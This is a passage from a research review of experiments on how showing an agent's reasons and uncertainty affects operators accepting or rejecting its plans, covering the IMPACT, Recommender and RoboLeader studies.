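Showing uncertainty can also make people less confident in their decisions. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), users of a scheduling tool were less confident when it showed the uncertainty in its forecasts, and adding the forecasts' past performance did not significantly raise their confidence. Lower confidence would be good if the users had been overconfident, but the study doesn't show whether they were, because confidence was not significantly related to performance. *The Impact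 of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps* (2026) finds few studies of how showing uncertainty affects trust in maps, and concludes that the effect depends on the kind of uncertainty, its size and the audience.

Zou and Borst's survey suggests that what operators want to see also depends on their job. They asked twelve air traffic controllers and twelve drone experts about displays for a system that routes drones around crewed aircraft. The drone experts liked to see the probability that two aircraft would come too close. Controllers cared more about where this would happen and how small the gap would be, and one said the priority would be to increase the separation, not to compare probabilities.

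Designers have not settled on a common visual code either. The table shows how the same cues have changed meaning among closely related designs.

| Cue | Meaning | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Larger icon | The vehicle will arrive sooner | Kilgore and Voshell's map |
| Larger icon | The vehicle suits the plan better | Chen and colleagues' 2014 proposal for IMPACT |
| Smaller icon | The information is less certain | Chen and colleagues' 2014 principles for the squad robot |
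| Fainter icon | The vehicle's sensors suit the task less well | Kilgore and Voshell's map |
| Fainter icon | The vehicle's capabilities or timing are uncertain | The later IMPACT display |
| More opaque icon | The information is less certain | Chen and colleagues' 2014 principles for the squad robot |

An operator who moved from Kilgore and Voshell's map to the later IMPACT display could mistake a vehicle with uncertain timing for one with the wrong sensors. Cha and colleagues recommend consistency between displays as one of thirteen general design principles, and these designs do not follow it.

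### Words, pictures and separate screens

Graphics do not always have a large advantage over text when the two are compared directly. In one study, pilots had to reach a point at a set time, and the graphic was a box around the aircraft that turned blue if they were early and magenta if they were late. Pilots performed only slightly better with graphics than with text.

Graphics are probably best for comparing quantities, and text for giving specific reasons. The later IMPACT display marks an uncertain forecast with a hollow circle and explains the cause in yellow text at the same height on the screen. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) proposes that displays for autonomous ships trace the collision rules behind a manoeuvre, which would be hard to do with size or colour alone. Chen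 and colleagues describe an icon that combines five kinds of evidence about risk and trust, and they warn that operators would struggle to remember all the combinations or tell similar ones apart.

Two of the thirteen principles concern where information appears. Frequently used information should be easy to reach, and items the operator must combine should be placed together. The first IMPACT display broke the second of these by stacking the plans' pie charts vertically, so people had to compare them one feature at a time. The redesign put both plans on the same scales. Kilgore and Voshell also argue for integrated displays over pop-up windows and separate pages, but they did not test the two approaches against each other.

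The obvious drawback of integration is clutter. Zou and Borst's participants rated each item first from a written description and then from a drawing. After seeing the drawings, both the drone experts and the controllers rated the information less useful in simple traffic than they had before. In complex traffic, the drone experts' ratings also fell, but the controllers' rose. More than a quarter of the controllers never wanted to see the algorithm's inner workings, although participants generally considered these more useful when the routing failed. Participants were judging drawings, and people might choose differently while handling live traffic.

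Hiding details until the operator asks for them reduces clutter, and Cha and colleagues suggest doing this for the squad robot's underlying logic. But people ask only when something looks wrong, and a plan based on an outdated record can look normal.

Kilgore and Voshell offer a partial solution for events that designers can anticipate. When a drone's route will take it out of range of its emergency landing site, the display keeps the warning small at first, showing only a thin mark across the route. As the drone approaches, the mark thickens and the display adds the details the operator now needs, including a suggested alternative site.

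## Choosing between an agent's plans: the IMPACT experiments

Researchers tested the IMPACT displays on people who had to choose between an agent's plans. The US Department of Defense funded IMPACT (Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies), the prototype for guarding a coastal base. "UxV" covers uncrewed vehicles of every kind. IMPACT's operators use "play-calling", an idea from American football, to pick a ready-made plan from a playbook instead of steering each vehicle.

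### The base-defence task

In the experiments, a participant directs two aircraft, two ground vehicles and two boats to defend a base. A simulated commander sets each mission. The agent then recommends Plan A and offers Plan B as a backup, and the participant chooses one. The plans differ in speed, sensor coverage and how well the vehicles' equipment suits the job.

The participant also has information that the agent lacks. Bhaskara describes four intelligence messages that arrive before each mission, with patrol reports, vehicle updates or news from the commander. Two of the four are relevant. In three out of eight missions, this information makes Plan B the better choice. The participant is then in the same position as the operator who knows that a ground crew has fitted Drone A with a thermal camera.

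Suppose a man is missing near the base, and the participant learns from a message that the commander now wants the widest possible search, even if it takes longer. The agent is still working from the old orders and recommends the plan with the fastest aircraft. If the display shows only vehicles and routes, the participant has to remember the message, compare the coverage of the two plans and work out which one fits. If it also shows that the agent gave speed the most weight, the conflict with the message is easy to see. Uncertainty information could expose a different mistake. If the display shows that the agent assumes a short search, and a patrol has just found that the man left the area hours ago, the participant has good reason to doubt the plan.

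### Adding reasons, then uncertainty

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had every participant complete eight missions on each of three displays. The basic display described each plan in a few words, such as a search of a particular sector. The next display added the agent's reasons in a text box and in a "sprocket", a chart whose wedges varied in size and colour to show factors such as speed and coverage. The fullest display also showed where the agent was uncertain. It marked the uncertain item with a see-through wedge or vehicle icon and gave the cause in a line of text, for example that the agent did not know how fog would affect speed.

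The table shows the acceptance and rejection rates that Bhaskara gives for this experiment. The last column combines them, based on five correct recommendations and three wrong ones in every eight missions.

| Display | Correct plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected | Right choices overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

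With the basic display, participants caught bad plans only slightly more often than chance. Reading messages and comparing plans made them about six percentage points more accurate than if they had always chosen Plan A, which was correct on 62.5% of missions.

Giving the agent's reasons significantly improved how often people accepted correct plans and rejected wrong ones. Adding uncertainty information significantly raised the rejection of wrong plans by another 14 percentage points, but the two-point rise in acceptance of correct plans was not significant. Since people didn't also turn down more correct plans, the uncertainty information seems to have helped them tell correct plans from wrong ones rather than just making them more wary.

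How it helped is less clear. Participants could check the statement about fog against the messages, so it may have worked partly as a hint about which message to reread. Such a hint would be most useful when the doubtful factor was also the one that made Plan A wrong. Labels that gave only the aid's level of confidence offered no such hint, which could explain why later Australian studies found no overall benefit from them.

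Each participant saw only three wrong plans on each display, so the rise from 67% to 81% means that the average participant rejected about 2.4 of the three instead of 2.0. This difference can still be reliable across a group, but a score out of three is a rough measure of how well any one person used the display.

Mercado and colleagues found that participants took no longer to decide with the fuller displays, and that their workload did not increase, according to both their own ratings and objective measures. They contrast this with earlier research, in which transparency improved performance and trust calibration but slowed people down and increased their workload. One plausible explanation is that participants had more to read but less to work out, as van de Merwe and colleagues suggested could happen.

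Participants rated the two fuller displays as more usable than the basic one, with no significant difference between them. According to Bhaskara, trust in how the agent analysed information did not differ between displays. Mercado and colleagues had expected this because the information behind the recommendations was always accurate, even when the recommendations were wrong. But participants trusted the agent's suggestions and decisions more with the fullest display than with the basic one, while the display with reasons alone did not differ significantly from either.

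The agent was wrong on three out of eight missions with every display, so its reliability gave people no reason to trust it more when the display was fuller. But the fullest display made the agent safer to use, because people caught more of its mistakes. That justifies relying more on plans they have checked, but not thinking more highly of the agent's judgement. The trust questionnaire can't show which of these the participants had in mind.

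### Separating uncertainty from forecasts

Mercado and colleagues treated uncertainty as part of Level 3 and did not test it separately from forecasts. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, studied 53 students, each of whom also used three displays:

- Levels 1 and 2: the plans, the weight the agent gave to factors such as time and fuel, and short statements of its reasons, such as which aircraft was fastest.
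- Levels 1, 2 and 3: the same information with forecasts added. The redesigned display showed them on its four scales, and a sentence described what would probably happen.
- Levels 1, 2 and 3 with uncertainty: everything above, and a statement of what the agent did not know and what it had assumed instead. In one example, it did not know how long a search would take and assumed that it would be short.

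The total number of correct choices differed between displays (F(2,104) = 10.31). The F statistic compares the differences between displays with the variation left after accounting for each person's average score. If the displays had no effect, a value this large would occur less than once in 10,000 experiments. This F value also implies that the display accounts for about 17% of the within-person variation in scores.

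The significant difference was between the fullest display and the one with Levels 1 and 2, which an F test on all three displays could not show by itself. The difference held for correct acceptances and correct rejections separately, so the higher total did not come from people agreeing more or less often. But these two displays differ in both forecasts and uncertainty, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed to the gain. An earlier report of the work gave no statistics for these results, so Bhaskara could establish only that people accepted the fewest correct plans with Levels 1 and 2 and the most with the fullest display.

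The 14-point gain in Mercado and colleagues' experiment is therefore the better evidence that uncertainty information helps, even though they did not set out to isolate its effect. Stowers and colleagues' results are consistent with that gain, but they would look much the same if forecasts had produced most of the benefit.

The published descriptions of the displays also differ, which adds to the difficulty. In the 2020 article, the basic display showed only vehicle locations and proposed routes, the next added reasoning, and the last added uncertainty. In Bhaskara's description of the 2016 work, the sparsest display already included reasons, and the next added forecasts. The middle display therefore tests the value of reasons under the 2020 description, but under Bhaskara's it tests the value of forecasts for people who already have reasons. Skraaning and colleagues' complaint about inconsistent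 levels thus applies even within a single line of research.

### Slower decisions and lower ratings

Students took a few seconds longer to decide with the fullest display than with Levels 1 and 2, but did not report significantly more workload. Stowers and colleagues consider the delay a minor drawback and attribute it to the time people needed to process the extra information. A few seconds would rarely matter when planning a long search, but they might matter when responding to a boat about to reach the base.

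The fullest display may also have improved choices partly by slowing people down, since people who spend longer on a decision often make fewer mistakes. This explanation fits Mercado and colleagues' experiment less well, because accuracy rose there but response times did not. But the two experiments used different screens, so the difference in timing might come from the redesign as much as from the information.

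Students made their best decisions with the display that showed uncertainty, but they rated it the least usable. They rated the display with forecasts but no uncertainty the most usable. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) evaluated a vehicle interface based on the SAT model through flash tests, a focus group and an experiment, and found a similar split. Usability seemed to fall when the interface showed uncertainty, while performance rose and people relied more on key parts of the screen. A design team that chose between these displays by asking users which they preferred might have rejected the most effective one.

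Trust ratings were also mixed. Students trusted the agent's analysis of information most when it reported its uncertainty, but trusted its suggestions most when it gave forecasts without uncertainty. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) likewise found that adding uncertainty to the interface did not raise trust further. An operator can reasonably think better of an agent for admitting gaps in its knowledge and still be less sure that Plan A will work.

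The 2020 article reports that trust calibration improved along with performance. But if researchers infer calibration from correct acceptances and rejections, as the 2014 SAT report does, the two improvements are the same result.

### A critical agent and a complimentary one

The wording of an agent's messages can also affect how people respond. An agent can make the same comparison by criticising one plan as slow or praising the other as fast. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency And Communication Framing On Human-Agent Teaming*, Wohleber, Stowers and colleagues (2017) compared messages framed as criticism with messages framed as compliments, and varied how transparent the agent was. They analysed data from 26 participants.

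People trusted the critical agent more and thought better of it at every level of transparency. Framing had an especially strong effect when transparency was low, perhaps because participants had little else to judge the agent by. A critical tone may lead people to think the agent has examined the plans carefully, even if it hasn't.

As transparency increased, however, participants agreed with the critical agent less often, and their performance on the task did not differ. Both can be true because someone who rejects one more good plan and one more bad plan agrees with the agent on two fewer missions but makes the same number of correct choices, so less agreement is not evidence of better judgement. The participants' attitude and behaviour also diverged, which is consistent with Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance.

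The experiment had only 26 participants and could easily have missed a modest effect on performance, so it is weak evidence that tone has no effect on accuracy. It still gives designers a reason to test an agent's tone before adopting it, since a change of wording can raise trust without any sign that people are choosing better.

### From the laboratory to a real base

Stowers and colleagues' participants were students, and van de Merwe and colleagues found that most studies of transparency use people without experience of the job. Trained operators might gain less from a display of reasons, because they already know which aircraft is fastest and which ground vehicle can avoid pedestrians. But they might gain more from uncertainty information, because they know how to deal with fog. The IMPACT results don't show which effect would be larger.

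Operators had only two plans to choose from, so they could correctly reject one on a vague suspicion. On a real base, they would need to understand what was wrong with the plan well enough to fix it, and the experiments did not measure that understanding.

The agent's mistakes also all came from reasoning with accurate but incomplete information, and it truthfully told participants why it preferred Plan A. An agent with a faulty sensor or a badly designed planning method could give false reasons for a bad plan, and a more detailed display might then make that plan more convincing. The IMPACT experiments provide evidence about agents that lack some relevant information, which is a common and important case, but they do not show how people would handle misleading reasons.

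An agent that failed on three missions in eight would probably not enter service, and an agent's failure rate strongly affects how much a better display helps. If the agent were right 95% of the time, a participant with the rates from Mercado and colleagues' fullest display would choose correctly on about 89% of missions, while someone who accepted every plan without checking it would choose correctly on 95%. Accepting every plan would be the better policy for any agent that was right on more than about 88% of missions. The 14-point improvement in catching bad plans would also matter less with the 95% agent, because it would apply to only one mission in 20 and prevent fewer than one mistake in 100 missions.

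These figures hold only if people would accept and reject plans at the same rates as in the experiment, which is unlikely. Operators who rarely saw a bad plan would probably accept more plans, both good and bad. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally serious. Rejecting a slightly faster search does little harm, but approving a plan that sends a vehicle into danger could do a great deal, so a display that prevents a few such approvals might well be worth including.

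The effects of the kind and amount of information on these displays are also hard to separate. Each fuller display kept everything on the sparser one and added more, as in all 17 studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed. People who saw the line about fog were therefore both told that the agent was uncertain and reminded of the fog. A fairer comparison would keep the amount of text the same, for example by replacing that line with one that only reports fog over the search area. If people caught just as many bad plans with the weather report, the benefit would have come from mentioning the fog rather than from stating the agent's uncertainty.

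## Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

Mercado and colleagues' fullest IMPACT display helped people accept correct plans and reject wrong ones. Researchers at the University of Western Australia, who use the Recommender task, however, have usually found that with a fuller display people accept more of the Recommender's good advice but reject no more of its bad advice.

An invented mission shows what catching bad advice involves. Travel time counts for 80% of the decision, and the two vehicles are otherwise equal. In clear weather, Vehicle 1 would take 20 minutes and Vehicle 2 would take 25. A storm on Vehicle 1's route adds 14 minutes, so Vehicle 2 is the better choice. If the Recommender adds only 4 minutes for the storm, it estimates 24 minutes for Vehicle 1 and wrongly proposes that vehicle. If it adds 10, it estimates 30 minutes for Vehicle 1 and correctly proposes Vehicle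 2, despite underestimating the delay.

With the basic display, the operator has to do these sums. The bar charts on the fuller display show the Recommender's score for each vehicle and the amount it added for each condition, so the operator can compare the "+4" on the bar chart with the "+14" on the map. The fuller display also labels each vehicle "better" or "poorer" on each quality and outlines the better bar in green. When the Recommender makes a mistake, these labels and outlines can be wrong too. The operator will find the error by comparing the numbers, but the green outlines alone will seem to support the wrong vehicle.

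The researchers treat the fuller display as roughly equivalent to all three SAT levels, so comparing it with the basic display tests reasons and projected outcomes together.

### Telling judgement from agreement

In signal detection theory, sensitivity (d′) measures how well an operator tells good advice from bad, and response bias (c) measures how far they lean towards agreeing:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

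c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate, and F is the share of wrong advice that the operator accepts, or 1 minus the correct rejection rate. The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the centre of a normal distribution, in standard deviations. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%.

Signal detection theory assumes that each plan gives the operator an impression of how good it is. Good plans make a better impression on average, but the impressions of good and bad plans overlap. The operator accepts any plan whose impression is above some threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the average impressions of good and bad plans, and it is zero for someone who accepts both equally often. Response bias, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative c means that the threshold is below the midpoint and the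 operator leans towards accepting plans.

Rates of 0% and 100% would make z infinite, so the researchers adjust them slightly. A student who rejects all ten wrong plans in a block of 50 missions counts as having accepted 5% of those plans.

The next table uses example rates for 100 missions with an aid that is right on 80. The hit rates match those Tatasciore and colleagues found in one of their 2025 experiments.

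| | Basic display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted, out of 80 | 70.4 (88%) | 73.6 (92%) |
| Wrong advice rejected, out of 20 | 14 (70%) | 13 (65%) |
| Wrong advice accepted | 6 | 7 |
| Right choices overall | 84.4 | 86.6 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.33 | −0.51 |

With the fuller display, the operator accepts 3.2 more good plans and one more bad plan, a net gain of 2.2 right choices. The hit rate rises by four points and the correct rejection rate falls by five, but the operator still makes more right choices overall because good plans are much more common than bad ones. Sensitivity, the ability to tell good plans from bad, hardly changes, but the operator clearly becomes more inclined to agree.

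The total score is therefore a poor measure of judgement. Someone who accepted 95% of the good plans and rejected only 51% of the bad ones would make 86.2 right choices, almost as many as the operator with the fuller display. But they would accept nearly ten of the 20 bad plans, and their d′ would be 1.67, slightly lower than that of the operator with the basic display.

The value of the fuller display in this example depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The display prevents 3.2 rejections of good advice and adds one acceptance of bad advice. In the laboratory, either mistake means that the worse vehicle goes. In the field, the display would do more harm than good if accepting a bad plan were more than 3.2 times as harmful as rejecting a good one.

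### What the fuller display improves

In a 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, 131 students each completed 100 missions with the basic display and 100 with the fuller one. The aid was right 75% of the time, and about half the students also saw labels showing its confidence. Among students without labels, the fuller display raised the rate of accepting correct advice from 85% to 91%, but the rate of rejecting wrong advice only from 72% to 73%. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell correct advice from wrong, rose from 1.79 to 2.18. Their response bias (c) fell from −0.23 to −0.40, which means they became more inclined to accept advice. Across all students, correct decisions took an average of 10.7 seconds with the fuller display and 11.7 with the basic one. Students also reported less workload with the fuller display and rated the aid as more trustworthy and usable.

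A single change can produce both higher sensitivity and a stronger bias. If H rises and F stays the same, d′ rises by the full change in z(H) and c falls by half of it. The students agreed with the aid more often because they accepted more of its good advice, so the shift in c is not, by itself, evidence that they had become careless.

But the rise in d′ could also have helped people reject more bad plans. If c had stayed at −0.23 while d′ rose to 2.18, the formulas imply that the correct rejection rate would have risen by about six percentage points. Instead, people only got better at accepting good plans.

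In 2025, Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six of their group's experiments and found the same pattern. For each measure, they averaged the differences between the two displays, giving more weight to the more precise estimates. The fuller display improved hits and sensitivity, made correct decisions faster, lowered workload, and raised ratings of trust and usability. But it also increased the bias towards agreeing and did not improve correct rejections.

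Two of the six experiments were new, and on their own they are weaker evidence. In one, 73 students used both displays, which varied from mission to mission. With the fuller display, their hit rate rose and their c fell from −0.30 to −0.48, but their sensitivity did not differ. The researchers suspect that switching between displays stopped students from developing a consistent way to use the extra information.

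In the other experiment, 88 students used each display in a separate block. In the last block, students using the fuller display had higher sensitivity than those using the basic display, but there was no such difference in the first block. The benefit may therefore require practice, so short experiments with novices could underestimate it.

The pooled result is limited because it comes from one research group's work on closely related versions of one task and leaves out at least one contrary experiment. All four older studies in the pool found better sensitivity with the fuller display. In the omitted experiment, which Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues published in 2021, greater transparency produced poorer sensitivity, fewer correct rejections and more agreement with the aid. The pool probably also omits *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft,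 Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), which found no gain in accuracy. There may be good reasons to leave these studies out, such as differences in the task or the displays, but the pooled averages are probably more favourable than the group's full record.

### Risk, reliability and time pressure

In Loft and colleagues' experiment, participants could check the aid's advice with a calculator, but using it cost them money. A bonus scheme made some decisions riskier than others. On high-risk decisions, participants checked the advice more often, rejected more of the wrong advice, and reported a higher workload.

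Greater transparency led participants to check advice with the calculator less often, even though the display was designed partly to help them verify it. They may have compared the display with the map instead. Greater transparency also removed the extra time they otherwise took over high-risk decisions. Both changes made participants more efficient, because their accuracy stayed the same.

How often the aid is right also matters. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, gave 193 people an aid that was reliable on either 65% or 90% of missions. Some had a medium display with the Recommender's final scores, and others had the fuller display, which also showed how it calculated them. Participants had to choose a plan and judge whether the Recommender's information was accurate, and a hit required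 both answers to be right.

With the medium display, people scored fewer hits using the 65% reliable aid, but with the fuller display the aid's reliability made no significant difference to hits. The researchers conclude that transparency removed the disuse that an unreliable aid tends to cause. However, some of the missing hits may have had another cause, because a participant who accepted a correct plan but misjudged the information also failed to score a hit.

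People with the fuller display still misused the aids by accepting some wrong plans. They rejected 76% of the wrong plans from the aid that was right 65% of the time, but only 65% of those from the aid that was right 90% of the time. The lower figure is a rough estimate because the more reliable aid gave each person at most 12 wrong plans. At these rates, people would accept fewer wrong plans from the more reliable aid. In 100 missions, it would give 10 wrong plans and people would accept 3.5 of them, while the less reliable aid would give 35 and people would accept 8.4.

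In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. With 12 seconds, participants used the aid less accurately and reported more workload. The fuller display improved accuracy overall but did not offset these effects. Students in the 2024 experiment took about 12 seconds to make a correct decision when they had up to 25, so the shorter limit probably left little time to check the aid's advice on the harder missions.

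Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft found a similar result in 2023 when they gave participants other tasks to do by hand alongside the missions. The fuller display still improved sensitivity, mainly by increasing hits, but it did not eliminate the drop in performance caused by the extra work. Real operators often have both other duties and little time, so they may benefit less from the display than these averages suggest.

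### Labels that show the aid's confidence

If people cannot check everything, a designer could mark the advice that most needs checking. In the 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, 67 of the students saw a label with every recommendation, indicating whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They learned in training that these meant 90% and 60% confident. The labels were accurate, since five of every 50 highly confident recommendations were wrong, as were 20 of every 50 somewhat confident ones.

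Students with the labels did no better overall than students without them, although they clearly used them:

| Label | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Time for a correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat confident | 87% | 74% | 12.0 seconds |
| Highly confident | 91% | 64% | 10.3 seconds |

The labels changed how readily students agreed with the advice, but students were no better at telling good advice from bad with one label than with the other. The researchers had thought that a low-confidence label might prompt students to study the fuller display more closely, which would have helped them both accept good advice and reject bad advice more often. But the labels had much the same effect with either display.

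Given these rates, checking was worthwhile on somewhat confident missions, where students made the right choice about 82% of the time, compared with 60% if they had accepted every plan. On highly confident missions, they were right about 88% of the time and would have scored 90% by accepting every plan. Checking those plans caught some bad ones but gained the students nothing on average.

McGuirl and Sarter had more success with confidence information in a study of pilots dealing with in-flight icing. Their aid was right only 25% of the time when it reported low confidence, so pilots could do well by rejecting all such advice, and some adopted that strategy. The same strategy would fail with the Recommender, because its somewhat confident advice is more often right than wrong.

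In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a different laboratory found no benefit from confidence estimates in a simulated task of avoiding ship collisions (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025). However, people who were told beforehand which features of the situation the aid considered followed it more and performed better. Knowing how an aid works may be more useful than knowing how sure it is, because it gives the operator some idea of what the aid could have missed.

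### Information without a recommendation

All these experiments gave participants a recommendation, so we can't tell from them whether the extra information is useful on its own. Some researchers argue that a recommendation discourages people from examining the evidence, and that a display might work better without one.

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested this with 142 students. Each student received no extra information, a medium amount or a high amount, and completed 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without. The recommendations were correct 82.5% of the time.

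When students had a recommendation, those who also had extra information chose the right vehicle on 91% of missions, significantly more often than those who had none. Without a recommendation, students with extra information chose correctly on 86% of missions, which was not significantly different from students without it. But a direct test of whether the benefit of information depended on having a recommendation was not significant (p = .28), so the experiment doesn't establish that information helps only alongside a recommendation. It does count against the prediction that information would help more without one.

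Students who had both the information and the aid's recommendations scored 91%. Accepting every recommendation would have scored 82.5%, and students with only the information scored 86%, so those who had both were doing more than following the aid.

After each choice, students who had been given extra information also judged whether that information was accurate. They were right on 94% of missions without a recommendation and 93% with one. The difference was statistically significant, and it fits the idea that people examine information more closely when they have to decide for themselves. But a difference of one mission in 100 is too small to explain the bad plans that people accept in these experiments.

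Students took longer to make correct decisions when they had extra information (17.8 seconds compared with 14.2). Some of this delay may have come from judging accuracy, which students without the information did not have to do. The high-information group was faster than the medium-information group (15.7 seconds compared with 19.9) and reported less workload. A likely reason is that the medium-information display gave only final scores, so students had to redo the calculation to check a score, while the high-information display showed the steps.

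Some people may be unable to use the extra information well. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) compared the same three amounts of information and found that transparency improved accuracy only for people with better attention control, the ability to stay focused on what matters and ignore distractions. Gegoff and colleagues also measured attention control in their students, so the two papers may share participants and should not count as independent evidence that transparency works. If the finding holds up, an average gain of a few percentage points could reflect a larger gain for some operators and none for others.

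### Why people accept bad advice

One explanation is that checking has little expected benefit. Models of supervisory monitoring predict that people look at information more when they expect it to be useful and less when it takes more time or effort to obtain. When an aid is right 80% of the time, four out of five checks will only confirm advice that the operator could have accepted without checking. The expected benefit shrinks further as the aid becomes more reliable.

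Several results fit this account. People rejected fewer wrong plans when the aid was usually right and when its label showed high confidence. In the experiment by Loft and colleagues, they also rejected more wrong advice when the stakes were higher. Tatasciore and colleagues varied the stakes in the same way in 2025 but found no effect on correct rejections. Loft and colleagues' participants had a calculator, which may have made it easier to act on their extra caution.

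The fuller display makes each check easier, so it should encourage more checking. The low expected value of checking therefore does not fully explain why the display fails to help. People may be using the saved effort to finish sooner, which would fit the faster decisions in the pooled analysis, though more efficient checking would also make decisions faster.

A different explanation is that an operator might see the evidence but defer to the recommendation, giving it too much weight. *Automated decision aids* (2022) used a model in which people accumulate evidence until they have enough to choose. Participants mostly treated an unreliable aid as an adviser, but counted a reliable aid's advice directly as evidence for the recommended choice. Those who trusted the aid more counted its advice this way to a greater extent.

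*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* reports similar results. People with an aid did better than people without one, but worse than the aid would have done alone. Transparency did not significantly affect their performance. When the researchers suddenly withdrew the aid, participants showed little sign of having learned to do the task themselves. Their earlier improvement had apparently come mostly from the aid's accuracy rather than their own judgement.

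Operators may also accept bad plans partly because rejecting them takes more work. To reject the bad plan in the storm example, the operator has to notice that "+4" should be "+14", correct Vehicle 1's time to 34 minutes, and see that Vehicle 1 is slower than Vehicle 2. Accepting a good plan takes no correction, and the green outlines support it. An operator who runs short of time, or who finds an error but isn't sure it matters, may accept the plan anyway.

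The experiments do not separate these explanations because they recorded choices and times but not what people looked at. The researchers suggest tracking participants' eyes or hiding each piece of information until participants ask for it. If people never look at the storm symbol, they probably think checking isn't worth the effort. If they look at it and still accept the plan, deference or difficulty with the calculation is more likely.

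### What might help people catch it

Telling people to be more careful does not seem to work. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), participants whose trust was inappropriate received feedback telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. The feedback did not improve their accuracy or make the fuller display more useful.

Requiring people to judge the evidence does not ensure that they reject bad advice. In the 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, participants had to judge the information on every mission, and those with the fuller display still accepted 35% of the wrong plans from the aid that was 90% reliable. Letting students choose when to see the fuller display did not help them reject more bad advice either.

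Showing the recommendation later might reduce deference, but the evidence is limited. In one of their 2025 experiments, Tatasciore and colleagues gave students six seconds to study the map and the weightings before the advice appeared, and the fuller display still did not improve correct rejections. The vehicles' scores were hidden during those six seconds, so students could not make their own choice before seeing the advice. Requiring them to choose before seeing the recommendation would be a better test.

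The IMPACT results suggest that it is more promising to show exactly what the agent is unsure about, as the statement about fog did. For the Recommender, a separate program could compare the conditions on the map with those in the calculation and mark any difference, such as the missing ten minutes for the storm. The operator would then only have to work out whether the difference changed the answer. This would work for omissions and arithmetic errors, but not for a storm missing from both the map and the calculation.

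Any such change needs testing on good advice as well as bad, because a warning can lead people to reject more bad advice just by making them more suspicious. In the 2024 experiment, students rejected ten percentage points more of the wrong plans when the label read "somewhat confident" than when it read "highly confident", but they also accepted four points fewer of the correct ones. Suppose a warning had the same effect on every plan from an aid that was right 80% of the time. In 100 missions, the operator would reject two more bad plans and 3.2 more good ones. The warning would be worthwhile only if accepting a bad plan did more than 1.6 times as much harm as rejecting a good one.

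## An agent that directs several ground robots: the RoboLeader experiments

In an experiment with an agent called RoboLeader, giving people a short reason helped them reject bad advice, but adding one more detail removed most of the benefit. With the Recommender, a fuller display did not help people reject more bad advice.

The US Army Research Laboratory developed RoboLeader as an intermediary between one operator and a team of less capable robots. RoboLeader collects information from the robots, plans their routes and sends them commands, so the operator deals with a single agent. *Human-Agent Teaming For Effective Multirobot Management* (Barnes, Chen and colleagues, 2016) contrasts this arrangement with one in which separate agents manage the vehicles, make the plans and monitor the mission.

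An intermediary is useful because people who manage several robots directly can lose situation awareness and become overloaded. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports that early results with RoboLeader were mixed. In a 2010 test, missions finished sooner with RoboLeader, but operators were no better at spotting targets. In a 2013 study, giving RoboLeader more autonomy did not always improve performance or situation awareness, and the highest level sometimes made performance worse. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* attributes this to automation bias. The early studies also linked spatial ability to better target detection and situation awareness, and workload to the system's reliability and the operator's attention control.

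It was unclear whether operators in these studies had stopped paying attention or knew too little to overrule the agent. If they knew too little, giving them the agent's reasons should help.

### The convoy task

Wright and colleagues tested this in two experiments. The participant travels in a crewed vehicle, accompanied by a drone and an uncrewed ground vehicle, along a planned route through a simulated town. Icons on a map mark possible hazards, such as a bomb, a sniper or dense fog. A commander sends messages confirming some hazards and reporting that others have cleared.

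RoboLeader proposes a detour six times in each half-hour mission, and the convoy takes it only if the participant agrees. Four of the six proposals are correct. The participant should reject the other two because of information in the commander's messages. All participants receive enough information to choose correctly without RoboLeader.

Meanwhile, the participant watches camera feeds and clicks on hostile targets among civilians and friendly soldiers. A message arrives about every 30 seconds, and some are meant for other units. The commander also asks 18 questions per mission to test situation awareness, such as how many dump trucks the convoy has passed or how safe the current route will be. The simulation pauses while the participant considers a detour, so the decision has no time limit.

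Each experiment had 60 participants, with an average age of about 21, in three groups of 20. Each group completed three missions with one kind of message:

- No reason: RoboLeader says only that it recommends a change of route.
- Reason: It also names the hazard, such as dense fog.
- Reason and age: It also says how long ago it received the information, such as one hour.

The researchers call these levels of agent reasoning transparency. They predicted that showing the reason would reduce complacency and that also showing the reason's age would increase complacency again. They measured complacency by counting how often people accepted wrong advice, usually called misuse.

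Each session lasted about three and a half hours, including training. Across the two experiments, the researchers dismissed five people who fell asleep, so the results exclude some of the people who found it hardest to stay alert.

### Complacency falls, then returns

In the first experiment, the map showed hazards only on the original route. Participants knew nothing about the detour except that it was at least as safe. The table gives the average results for each group.

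| Measure | No reason | Reason | Reason and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Correct advice rejected, out of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Right decisions, out of 18 | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
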